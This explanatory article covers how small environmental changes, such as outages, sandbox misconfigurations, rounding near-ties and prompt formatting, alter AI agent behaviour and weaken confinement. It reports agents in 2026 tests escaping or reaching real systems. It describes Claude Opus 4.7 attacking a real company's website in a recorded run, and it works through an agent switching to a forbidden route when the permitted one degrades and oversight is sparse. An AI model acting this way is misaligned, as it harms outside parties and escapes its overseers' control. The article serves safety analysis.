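# Sensitivity of AI behaviour to small environmental changes, and the fragility of confinement

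## What does the claim say?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over many steps, running programs, reading files and sending requests to other machines. Confinement means keeping such a system safe by limiting what it can reach or affect. Both the agent's behaviour and the protection that confinement gives depend on the agent's surroundings, which constantly change in small ways. For example, a server goes down, or someone edits a line of the instructions or leaves a network port open. How much such changes matter became a practical question in 2026, when agents under test at several organisations acted on real computer systems outside the tests.

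The idea that small changes matter runs together three claims that need different evidence. An invented case helps to pull them apart.

### A server goes offline

Suppose a company uses an agent to collect a sales report every Monday. The agent copies the report from the one server named in its instructions to a shared folder. It runs in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to separate a program from other systems. The designers intended the sandbox's network setting to allow connections only within the company.

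One Monday the server is offline, and the agent's request gets no reply. The agent may report that the file is unavailable and stop, or it may try other addresses in search of a copy. If the network is closed to the outside, a search beyond the company fails and leaves a few error lines in a log. But if someone misconfigured the sandbox weeks ago and left the whole internet open, the agent may find an unrelated firm's machine, mistake it for a backup and copy that firm's customer records.

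| | Network closed, as intended | Network open by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Server online | The agent collects the report | The agent collects the report, and nobody notices the setting |
| Server offline | The agent stops, or looks outside and fails | The agent stops, or looks outside and reaches a stranger's machine |

Harm to an outsider appears in only one cell, which combines the outage, the wrong setting and an agent that looks elsewhere. The wrong setting had no visible effect for weeks because the server was working and the agent had no reason to go anywhere else.

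The behaviour claim is that a small change in the environment alters what the system does. In the table, this is the change from the upper row to the lower, where the server fails and an agent that used to copy one file starts to search. The consequence claim is that the same action has different consequences because a barrier is missing. This is the difference between the left and right cells of the lower row, where the agent tries the same address in both but reaches it only on the open network.

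The transfer claim is that a test result from one environment does not carry over to a slightly different one. In the story, the company had rehearsed an outage a hundred times on a test network before putting the agent to work, and the agent stopped every time. In those rehearsals, the server replied that it was down for maintenance until noon. During the real outage on Monday, the server didn't reply at all, and the agent treated this as a fault to work around.

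The behaviour claim and the consequence claim can each be true without the other. An agent that looked elsewhere at every outage would still be harmless or harmful depending on the network setting, and a very erratic agent in a sound sandbox might never hurt anyone outside it. The transfer claim is about evidence and can rest on either of the other two. A rehearsal may mislead because the agent acts differently in real use, or because the same act then reaches something real.

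The separation between an agent's behaviour and its consequences holds only for a single action. When the agent tries an outside address, a closed network returns an error and an open one returns someone's web page, and the agent chooses its next step based on the response. A missing barrier therefore changes only the consequences at first, but a few steps later it has changed the behaviour too.

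Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a similar distinction for its own products. *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of a deployment into the probability that something goes wrong and the size of the harm that could follow. In an invented example, an agent that searches outside in 20 of every 100 outages has a failure rate of 20 percent whatever the network setting. The setting determines whether those searches are harmless or cause another firm to lose its customer records.

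In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, complains that people have lumped the 2026 incidents together. He says that in one case agents found a way out, in others testers had connected them to the internet by accident, and in another testers had given them access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also distinguishes access by misconfiguration from deliberate access. Only the accidental connections fit the consequence claim neatly.

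### Models, agents and runs

The model inside an agent is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called random sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token.

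An agent is a model that works in a loop, taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) formalizes this loop. At step *k*, the model receives a context *C<sub>k</sub>*, which holds everything so far, and generates a response *G<sub>k</sub>*, which may include a call to a tool. The environment then returns a result *R<sub>k</sub>*, which joins the context for the next step. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the last action. On the bad Monday, *G*<sub>1</sub> is the request for the file and *R*<sub>1</sub> is a time-out.

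Because the loop acts on real files and machines, its errors affect more than text. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents built on the open-source framework OpenClaw, explains that autonomy and access bring new risks because small conceptual mistakes can grow into irreversible system-level actions.

The environment is everything outside the model that affects a run: instructions, files, tools, network, clock, hardware, and other people or programs. It includes the scaffold, which is the software that calls the model in a loop and gives it access to tools, though Bjarnason and colleagues count the scaffold as part of the agent. In their experiments, the model Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5 percent of 500 programming tasks with one scaffold and 34.9 percent with another.

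Runs also differ when nobody has changed anything. Bjarnason and colleagues gave each of their agents the same tasks ten times under identical settings. They estimated that one agent, over five attempts at each task, would succeed at least once on 52.9 percent of tasks but every time on only 15.5 percent. On about 37 percent of tasks, then, it would succeed on some attempts and fail on others. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, which they attribute partly to the software that runs the model, where rounding, parallel processing and the grouping of requests all affect the arithmetic. So the agent that went looking on Monday might have stopped if someone had run it again.

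### What confinement is for

Computer scientists have studied confinement since Butler Lampson posed the problem for ordinary programs in 1973, and later writers proposed keeping a superhuman AI in a box. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) applied the idea to testing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They define containment as preventing the system from tampering with its environment without authorisation and keeping the testers' observations of it reliable.

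A tester cannot safely use live systems to find out whether an agent does harm. Babcock and colleagues point out that the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. They ask for a container that blocks every channel the developers did not intend, most obviously internet access, and lets them restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards. It should also keep simultaneous experiments from communicating, protect the logs, and run checks that the AI cannot disable. Runs should be reproducible, with all randomness coming from an explicit seed (a number that fixes the sequence of random draws). In 2016, Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all these requirements. Ordinary test set-ups still fall short on reproducibility, since some variation remains at temperature 0.

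Developers also confine models during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and the developer strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. A half-trained model tries many actions, including bad ones, and a sandbox keeps those away from real systems. Anthropic reports that many of its training environments are simulations or have no contact with the real world. It also reports that monitors now halt training and test runs when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

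Agents are hard to confine in deployment because they need access to do work for users. A box with no network connection would be very safe, but useless for fetching a sales report. Babcock and colleagues grade confinement mechanisms by how much of a burden they impose. Light ones take about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium ones noticeably compromise performance or ease of development, and heavy ones severely hinder the system's usefulness. Commercial practice has moved towards more access. Anthropic now routinely grants Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

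### What "small" can mean

A change may be small because someone edited only a few words, because the physical difference is slight, such as one cable or one line in a settings file, or because the designer expected it to make no difference. A change that is small in one sense is often large in another. The outage stopped a whole machine, but it was small to a designer who assumed that the agent would just wait. The network setting is a single line in a file, but changing it can extend the agent's reach from a handful of machines to the entire internet, which no competent designer would call negligible. The designer in the story knew that the setting mattered but was wrong about what it was set to.

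Counting edited words is the least reliable of these measures. Deleting "only" from "Use only the reports server" removes just one word in five, but it turns a restriction into a suggestion. Adding or removing "not" or "unless" can also change which systems and actions a task permits, because each word governs the rest of its sentence. An agent that searches more widely after "only" is deleted has read the instruction correctly. It would show fragility if, for example, it searched more widely after someone replaced "server" with "machine", since a careful human reader would see no new permission in that change.

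Some evidence comes from resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often with edited evidence, to see how often it acts differently. Anthropic did this with a run in which its model Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company's website, believing the site was part of an exercise. The model acted against the site in about 69 percent of restarts from the unedited record. The rate was about 67 percent when Anthropic inserted a registration record showing a business several years old, and about 23 percent when it inserted a notice on the site that access was not permitted. In most of that 23 percent, the model only read data and did not alter anything.

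Both insertions were short, so their length would not have predicted the difference in their effects. The registration record confirmed that the company was real, which the model had already accepted, while the notice concerned permission, which the model had taken for granted. The effect depended on whether the new text touched an assumption behind the model's conduct, and that is hard to know before running the experiment. The percentages come from restarts in the middle of a single recorded run, so they describe that situation and should not be read as general rates.

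### What would count against each claim

The behaviour claim is almost impossible to refute if it says only that a small change can sometimes alter an AI's behaviour, because one well-measured example establishes it and no finite search can rule it out. The version worth debating is about how often changes that a designer would dismiss affect behaviour, and by how much.

Answering that takes many runs with the change and many without, because one run of each shows almost nothing. Suppose the agent looks elsewhere in about 20 percent of outages, and a tester makes 100 runs under each condition. Chance alone will often produce a gap of several percentage points between the two conditions. The gap has to reach roughly 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation by the usual 95 percent standard.

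*Propensity Inference* (2026), an example of the kind of study required, estimates how 12 environmental factors shift the rate of unsanctioned actions, meaning actions outside the scope of the task or against its rules. It expresses each effect as an odds ratio. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds ratio is the odds with the factor divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 2 corresponds to a rise from 2 percent to about 4 percent, or from 50 percent to about 67 percent. A ratio of 1 means no effect. The behaviour claim would be hard to defend as a general statement if a broad sample of supposedly negligible changes gave ratios close to 1, with enough runs to exclude larger values. It would also be much less interesting if every large effect came from edits that changed what the instructions allowed.

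The natural test of the consequence claim is to hold the agent's action fixed and vary the barrier. The agent makes the same outside request with the network closed and then, on a replica, with it open. The missing barrier made no difference to the harm if every outside machine refuses the request, if a monitor halts the run before anything happens, or if the damage was internal all along, say because the agent deleted the company's own files while searching. Hardly anyone disputes that a missing barrier lets something through. The further claim that one missing barrier is enough to cause harm could be wrong, and a record of systems that lost single barriers without harm would count against it.

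The transfer claim would be false if a rate measured in one environment predicted the rates in several slightly different ones to within sampling error. Results could also carry over partially, with absolute rates changing between environments while the effect of a given factor stays about the same. *Propensity Inference* focuses on relative effects rather than absolute rates.

Unexpected behaviour after a clean test does not by itself support the transfer claim. If an agent looks elsewhere in 1 percent of outages, there is more than a one-in-three chance that it will never do so in a test of 100 outages. If it then looks elsewhere during a real outage, the test may have been representative but too short.

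The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that an agent may behave differently if it knows it is being tested. The test would then differ from real use in a way that can't be measured by counting edited words or changed settings. A test can also show more misconduct than ordinary use would. After one of its own agents misbehaved in a test in 2026, AISI cautioned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not yet say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

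## How can a small change have a large effect?

Thresholds, feedback and chaos can each turn a small change into a large effect. "Small" here means physically slight, such as a rounding error inside a calculation or a fault that lowers a success rate by two percentage points. At a threshold, a slight shift in a number switches the system from one choice to another. Feedback carries that choice forward, because what an agent writes becomes part of its next input. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially under fixed rules. Randomness can produce similar-looking differences between runs even when nobody has changed anything, so a tester may blame a change that had no effect.

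### Near-ties between tokens

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every candidate token, and at temperature 0 it picks the token with the highest score. Suppose an agent has asked a server for a file and received no reply. The two leading candidates for its next token are "stop", with a score of 2.00, and "search", with a score of 1.99. If some change in the input raises the score of "search" by 0.02, to 2.01, the agent searches instead of stopping. If "stop" had scored 5.00, the same change would not have affected the choice.

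The choice changes exactly when another option's score gains on the top score by more than the gap between them. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* and test how much the gap matters in practice. They ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats that round differently. TinyLlama, a small model, wrote different text in the two formats on 59 of 100 mathematics problems. At the step where the texts first differed, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the scores were exactly tied. At matched steps in the problems where the texts agreed, the median gap was about 5.9. The rounding error that had built up inside the network was about the same in both groups, so its size did not explain which texts diverged.

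Du and colleagues recomputed the final scores more precisely, but only at steps where the gap was below 0.001. The share of identical texts rose from 41 to 63 percent, which supports this reading. Near-ties do not explain every divergence, however, because the gap was above that limit in 29 of the 59 diverging problems. Du and colleagues attribute those cases to error that had accumulated earlier in the run.

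A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so its rounding errors depend on the order in which it adds numbers. Suppose it rounds to a whole number after every addition. Adding 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 1,000, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1,001. The processors that run language models add up long lists of numbers, in an order that can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests they are handling. *Tree Speculative Decoding with In-Call KV Repair on a Commercial Static-Graph NPU* (2026) reports a real case like the "stop" and "search" example. In tracing one lost answer, it identifies a step where two ways of running the same model each gave a gap of 0.0625, but with opposite winners.

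Most choices are far from a tie. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the top two options at 2.6 million positions in generated text. The median was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. About 1 percent of positions had a gap below 0.1, and roughly one in 10,000 had a gap below 0.001. When rounding errors are small, the share of positions where they could flip the choice is proportional to their size. Making the arithmetic ten times more precise therefore makes flips ten times rarer, but only exact arithmetic removes them entirely. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) analyses 296 flips, all but one of which occurred at a gap of 0.25 or less.

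### What chance does to a threshold

The sharp switch from "stop" to "search" happens only at temperature 0. When the software samples at random from two candidates separated by a gap Δ, it picks the leading one with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−Δ/*T*</sup>), where *T* is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the shift of 0.02 lowers the probability of "stop" from 50.25 percent to 49.75 percent. At a temperature of 0.001, the same shift lowers it from 99.995 percent to 0.005 percent.

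With random sampling, a small change therefore shifts the probabilities of different outputs gradually instead of switching the output abruptly, but runs can also differ when nothing in the environment has changed. A tester can separate chance from the other mechanisms by repeating a run with nothing altered and every source of randomness fixed. When Du and colleagues did this, repeated runs in the same number format matched bit for bit, so the differences between formats came from rounding, not chance.

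### Outputs become inputs

Crossing a threshold would by itself change only one token. The change spreads because the software appends each chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes generation as a process whose state is the whole text so far. A fork is a point where two runs choose different tokens, and from then on they continue from slightly different prompts.

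A fork that is unlikely at any one step becomes likely over a long run. If the chance of a fork is 0.1 percent at each of 1,000 steps, the chance of no fork is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 percent, so about 63 percent of runs have at least one. The share of runs with a fork is below 10 percent for 100 steps and above 99 percent for 5,000.

This calculation assumes that every step carries the same independent risk, which is not quite true, since some stretches of text contain more close calls than others. Cooper and colleagues still found it useful. They estimated the chance of a flip per token, *p*, from the measured gaps and rounding errors, then used the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup> to predict how many problems would diverge over *L* tokens. Across 18 combinations of model, task and method, where measured divergence ranged from 0.08 to 100 percent, the prediction was typically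 about one and a half times the measured rate.

One disturbance was unintended. The standard prompt template for the model Llama-3.2 inserts the current date, so when a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 percent of prompts produced different text in comparisons that otherwise showed no divergence. This looked at first like a hardware fault.

Outputs that diverge often still lead to the same result. Du and colleagues ran the model Qwen2.5-3B on programming tasks in both number formats. The full texts matched on only 26.2 percent of tasks, but the two programs either both passed or both failed on 97.6 percent. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) compares ordinary generation with a faster method that should produce identical text. Two thirds of the outputs that differed from the original later shared a run of eight tokens with it.

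An agent's actions also affect what it reads next from its environment. Two runs that open with "I will check the server" and "Let me check the server" will probably send the same request and read the same reply, which makes the runs more alike again. If one run sends a request to a different machine, it reads something that the other run never receives. A difference in the wording of a plan is therefore usually less serious than a difference in the commands.

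Feedback can also make a system harder to disturb. At low temperatures, models sometimes get stuck in a loop, repeating the same phrase. Each repetition becomes part of the text and raises the probability the model gives to repeating the phrase again. Farid measured this in GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and found that the gap between the repeated token and the next most likely one widened with each cycle before levelling off. A small change that would have broken the loop at the start may therefore have no effect twenty repetitions later.

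### Chaos in the strict sense

In mathematics, a chaotic system follows fixed rules with no element of chance. It stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating cycle, and two nearly identical starting points separate exponentially on average. If the initial difference is δ<sub>0</sub>, the difference after *t* steps is roughly δ<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>λ*t*</sup> as long as it remains small, where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. Small differences grow when λ is positive and die out when it is negative. Because λ is defined as an average over an endless run, researchers estimate it over a limited number of steps and call the result a finite-time exponent.

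Suppose the difference between two runs starts at one millionth and grows exponentially at a rate λ of 0.1 per step. It reaches size 1 after about 138 steps. Starting the runs a thousand times closer together delays this only to about step 207. Changing the precision is therefore a practical way to tell chaos from near-ties, because better precision makes near-tie flips proportionally rarer but only delays divergence in a chaotic system by a fixed number of steps.

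Several studies from 2026 report chaos in language models, though in different places. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) examined a single pass through the network, before the model feeds any token back in as input. They took the list of numbers that represents a prompt, added a tiny disturbance in a chosen direction, and recorded how far the network's final internal state moved. Dividing that movement by the size of the disturbance gives an amplification factor. They repeated this over many sizes and directions, using 100 prompts from each of two collections for Llama-3.1-8B and ten from each for GPT-OSS-20B.

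Islam and colleagues distinguish three regimes by the size of the disturbance. Below a limit that depends on the prompt, rounding erases the disturbance and the output stays identical to the last bit. Somewhat larger disturbances survive, but rounding errors dominate and the output changes erratically. They call this regime chaotic. Even larger disturbances produce an orderly response, because the change in the input outweighs the rounding errors. Higher precision moved the boundaries between the regimes but did not remove them.

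The amplification factors in this study are very large on average, between about 260,000 and 8.8 million, because the calculation divides a rare jump by a tiny step. At most steps nothing moved, so the median factor was zero. Even the largest drift in the internal state was below 0.015. The gap between the top two tokens averaged between 0.5 and 1.0 and barely changed, so this noise would not normally have altered the next token.

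A small change can have a large effect when a model's top two candidates for the next token are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted the numerical representation of the prompt "The capital of France is" until the top two scores were almost equal. They then mapped which token scored highest under disturbances no larger than one hundred-millionth. The top token differed in about 16 percent of pairs of neighbouring points, and the map broke up into about 800 separate patches.

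This extreme sensitivity does not establish chaos in the strict sense. A single pass has a fixed number of layers, so there is no long run over which to average the growth, and the study does not estimate a Lyapunov exponent. The study's remedy also suggests that rounding is the cause. Along the most sensitive direction, a single measurement gave an amplification above 900, although the theoretical maximum was 615. Averaging 100 passes with a little added noise brought the estimate to about 600, as one would expect for a smooth function with rounding noise on top.

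In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) compared pairs of whole texts that a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters generated at temperature 0 from almost identical versions of the same prompt. In about 90 percent of pairs, the two runs at first chose the same tokens, and the difference between their internal states could shrink. At some point one token differed, and the runs then separated quickly until they were about as far apart as they could get.

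The study also shows that the effect of the disturbance depends on how much earlier text the model can use. When the model could use only the current token, the runs never diverged. They also did not diverge with a window of intermediate length, because the altered prompt dropped out of the window before it could change a choice. With a long window, the prompt remained available to the model, and the runs diverged after a delay.

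Jaca and colleagues consider the jumps compatible with chaos in a system that moves in discrete steps, and they point to other signs, such as fractal patterns in the internal states. But their evidence on the growth rate is weak, because the estimated exponent was negative until a token differed and exponential curves generally fitted the data poorly. They acknowledge that they could not obtain a robust overall exponent. They also could not check whether a much smaller disturbance would grow in the same way, because theirs was already close to the limit of numerical precision. Their results are better described as a threshold followed by feedback.

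*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Jones changed the feedback loop so that the model received a weighted average of all possible next tokens instead of one chosen token. The state of this loop can vary continuously, so he could calculate how nearby states separate. At some settings the loop settled into repeating text. At others it had no detectable cycle and its finite-time exponents were positive, meaning that nearby states moved apart over the period measured.

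Jones then ran 192 loops of each kind twice, changing only how the computer grouped them for processing. The text changed in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the repeating ones, and the chaotic pairs separated at about the step their exponents implied. These runs used very precise arithmetic. In a common 16-bit format, pairs of both kinds separated almost at once.

This result does not carry over to ordinary agents. As Jones notes, when the temperature in his loop approaches zero, the model feeds back one definite token at a time. The loop can then take only finitely many values, so it must eventually repeat. Ordinary generation differs from both versions of the loop because its text keeps growing, and Farid lists its Lyapunov exponent among the quantities nobody has measured. It is therefore an open question whether ordinary generation is strictly chaotic, but near-ties and feedback are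 enough to explain how a rounding error can lead to a different text.

### When the best plan switches

Near-ties also arise between whole plans, which reinforcement learning describes as policies. At each step, an agent takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state with some probability. A policy is a rule for choosing these actions. Its value is the expected total reward from following it, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

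A result called the simulation lemma limits how much a fixed policy's value can differ between two similar environments. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ ε<sub>R</sub>/(1 − γ) + γε<sub>T</sub>/(2(1 − γ)<sup>2</sup>)

Here *V* and *V̂* are the values of the same policy in the two environments. ε<sub>R</sub> is the largest difference in expected reward at any step, and ε<sub>T</sub> is the largest difference in the probabilities of the next state, summed over all states. Moving one percentage point of probability from one state to another makes ε<sub>T</sub> equal to 0.02. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the same bound for rewards on any scale.

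The limit shrinks smoothly to zero as the two environments become alike, so a fixed policy's value changes continuously, but it can still fall a long way over a long run. If ε<sub>T</sub> = 0.02 and the rewards are identical, the bound is 0.9 out of a maximum value of 10 when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.99, it is 99 out of 100, which is almost no limit. Lobel and Parr derive the tightest possible bound, 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε<sub>R</sub>)/(1 − γ(1 − ε<sub>T</sub>/2)), which gives about 0.83 and 50 in these two cases. In the worst case, the agent has a 1 percent chance at every step of moving from a state that always gives a reward to one that never does, and it cannot return.

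So far, the policy has been fixed. Lobel and Parr show that if an agent instead works out the best policy for a slightly wrong model of its environment, it loses at most twice the bound, so its performance also changes gradually. The lemma doesn't limit how much the agent's behaviour changes, however, and the best policy can switch completely at a point where two policies are equally good.

Suppose an agent can complete a task by a permitted route that succeeds 30 percent of the time or a forbidden one that succeeds 29 percent of the time. A fault then lowers the permitted route's success rate to 28 percent.

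| | Permitted route | Forbidden route | Choice of a pure success-maximiser | Its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 30% | 29% | Permitted | 30% |
| After the fault | 28% | 29% | Forbidden | 29% |

An agent that stayed on the permitted route would lose two points, which is the size of the fault. The agent that only maximises success loses just one point, but it switches from never using the forbidden route to always using it.

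Someone who looks only at the task score will almost certainly miss the switch in route. A drop from 30 to 29 percent would take about 16,000 runs under each condition to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level. The switch would be visible in a log of the routes from the first run after the fault. Totals can also hide changes in real data. In one comparison by Du and colleagues, changing the number format turned 9 of 100 answers from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, so the total rose by only one point.

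Real agents are unlikely to maximise success this strictly. In Anthropic's restarts of the Claude Opus 4.7 run, the model acted against the website only some of the time. An agent that chooses between the routes at random, with a mild preference for the better one, might take the forbidden route 45 percent of the time before the fault and 55 percent after it. This jump is much smaller than a strict maximiser's, but the agent was already breaking the rule in nearly half its runs before the fault. Training that rewards only success would make the jump larger, because it would strengthen whichever route worked more often.

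The fault changes the agent's choice because the permitted route led by only one point. A penalty for using the forbidden route can widen that lead. If the penalty is equivalent to losing 10 points of success, the forbidden route is worth 19 to the agent, and the permitted route leads by 11 points before the fault and by 9 after it. A larger fault can still make the agent switch, but only if it pushes the permitted route below 19 percent. The penalty also has to be likely. If an overseer notices the forbidden route only one time in 20, a 10-point penalty lowers its value by half a point on average, and the forbidden route still leads after the fault by 28.5 to 28.

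Widening margins can reduce performance. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari (2026) similarly trained a model to keep a larger gap between its top two candidate tokens. Flips caused by rounding fell by 35 percent, but accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 points. In the two-route example, keeping the agent on the permitted route after the fault lowers success by one point.

A firm rule removes the forbidden route from the comparison. The agent does not switch to that route however badly the permitted one performs, and if the permitted route stops working, the agent fails and reports the failure. The rule still depends on the agent recognising which route is forbidden. An agent that mistakes a stranger's machine for its own company's backup can follow the rule as it understands it and still copy the stranger's files.

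## How much do models vary when a change should not matter?

A change is "small" here if a designer would expect it to make no difference, such as a different processor, an extra blank line or a reworded question. Researchers usually give a model the same tasks with and without the change and compare how often it succeeds. The overall score can stay the same even when individual answers change, so counting changed answers can show a larger effect than comparing scores.

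### Hardware and batch size

The changes that should matter least leave the model's input the same. An operator may run the same model on a different type of graphics processor (GPU), split it across more GPUs, or process more requests in each batch. Each of these changes can alter the rounding errors in the model's calculations.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested how much the scores of four open models vary with the GPUs and batch size used. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two of them write out long reasoning before they answer. Each model answered five sets of mathematics and programming problems at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. In a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the AIME'24 competition problems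 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answer to a given problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. In a 32-bit format, its accuracy on these problems did not vary.

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, which makes the 9-point figure less alarming. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point. At least two set-ups produced different texts on over 90 percent of those problems, but most of these differences either did not change whether the answer was right or cancelled out in the total. The two models that do not write long reasoning stayed below 2 points even on AIME'24.

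Operators can remove this kind of variation by using more memory or computing time. Computing in 32 bits doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which cuts the memory by a third and leaves fewer than 3.4 percent of texts diverging. Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier method that removes the effect of batch size on a single type of GPU but slows the main calculation by about 20 percent. Their own method also gives identical results across types of GPU.

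### Formatting, and how to mark an answer

Changes to a prompt's layout can affect a model's accuracy even when they do not alter the prompt's meaning. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only separators, spacing, capital letters and list numbering. They tried ten layouts for each of 53 classification tasks and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 points, and on one task the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 points between layouts. The gap grows with the number of layouts tried, so it overstates the difference a user should expect from changing the layout once.

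These results made prompt sensitivity famous, but they depend on how the answers were marked. For their main results, Sclar and colleagues counted a model as correct if it gave the right answer the highest probability among the permitted answers, rather than marking what it wrote. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) object that this method often marks correct answers as wrong, as does software that searches the output for an answer in a fixed form. For example, a model gets no credit for writing "the second option" when the software expects "B".

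They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's measured accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates when they scored answers by comparing probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged the written answers against the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also supports the objection. Scoring each answer option by its most probable paraphrase, instead of its original wording alone, narrowed score gaps on ARC by 1.5 to 2.5 points.

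The objection invalidates much of the early evidence on totals, but it does not show that individual answers are stable. Hua and colleagues also asked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates and had people mark the answers. On 73 percent of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the share was only 52 percent. The template therefore seems to have affected whether the model answered correctly on about a quarter of the questions, although the totals hardly changed. A single differing answer among the 12 is enough to break the agreement, so this does not mean that each rewording has a one-in-four chance of changing the result.

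Rigid marking is also sometimes the right test. If another program has to read the answer, a model that writes "the second option" instead of "B" has failed.

### Wording and typing errors in recent models

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still treats prompt sensitivity as well documented, but one of its most striking examples, a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompt, comes from Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. More recent measurements give a mixed picture. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. For each kind of change they report the drop in accuracy under its most damaging version, averaged over the benchmarks. Some of their results, in percentage points, are:

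| Model | Typing errors, spacing and other word-level noise | Padding with blank lines, spaces or quotation marks | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding lowers the small open model's score a lot and the two commercial models' scores very little. Word-level noise lowers every model's score by 6 to 10 points, so using a larger model doesn't help much. Paraphrasing lowers scores very little for every model except GPT-5. The effect may be small partly because another language model wrote the paraphrases, which could have made untidy questions easier to read.

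These drops probably overstate the typical effect. Picking the most damaging version tends to select one that scored low partly by chance, and Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the drops include run-to-run noise. In their tests, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.8 points across three kinds of word-level noise, or 2.4 when it reasoned before answering.

They also report that altered prompts account for up to half of the variance in a model's results. The share can be this large even when wording affects only a few questions. Suppose a model faces ten questions, each in many wordings. It always answers eight correctly and gets the other two right in half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 90 percent, so the variance of its results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Changes of wording in those two questions contribute 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 of this, or 56 percent.

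Some recent checks found no clear effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two things in danger they would attend to first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Paraphrasing 262 of these prompts, with four answers to each, produced no statistically reliable shift in the choices. *KairosAgent* (2026) reworded a time-series forecasting agent's instructions about when to use its tools. Its accuracy changed by +0.2, −2.0 and +1.7 points in three subject areas, which looks more like noise than a trend.

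### Agents that repeat a task

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each coding agent ten times with the same setup, and the best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points, depending on the agent. In two runs at temperature 0, an agent tried to fix the same fault in the web framework Django. Its first 93 tokens were the same in both runs, but it then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and fixed the fault.

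A steady average can hide much of this variation. *AgentLens* (2026) ran an agent through 32 test scenarios five times. The agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than 1 on a scale of 100, but it passed only 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. On one complicated office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a model's score ranged from 0 to 0.68 out of 1, although the software started from an identical state each time.

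Researchers describe this unsteadiness with pass@*k*, the chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries, and pass^*k*, the chance of succeeding in all *k*. If an agent has a fixed chance *p* of completing a task, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> and pass^*k* is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

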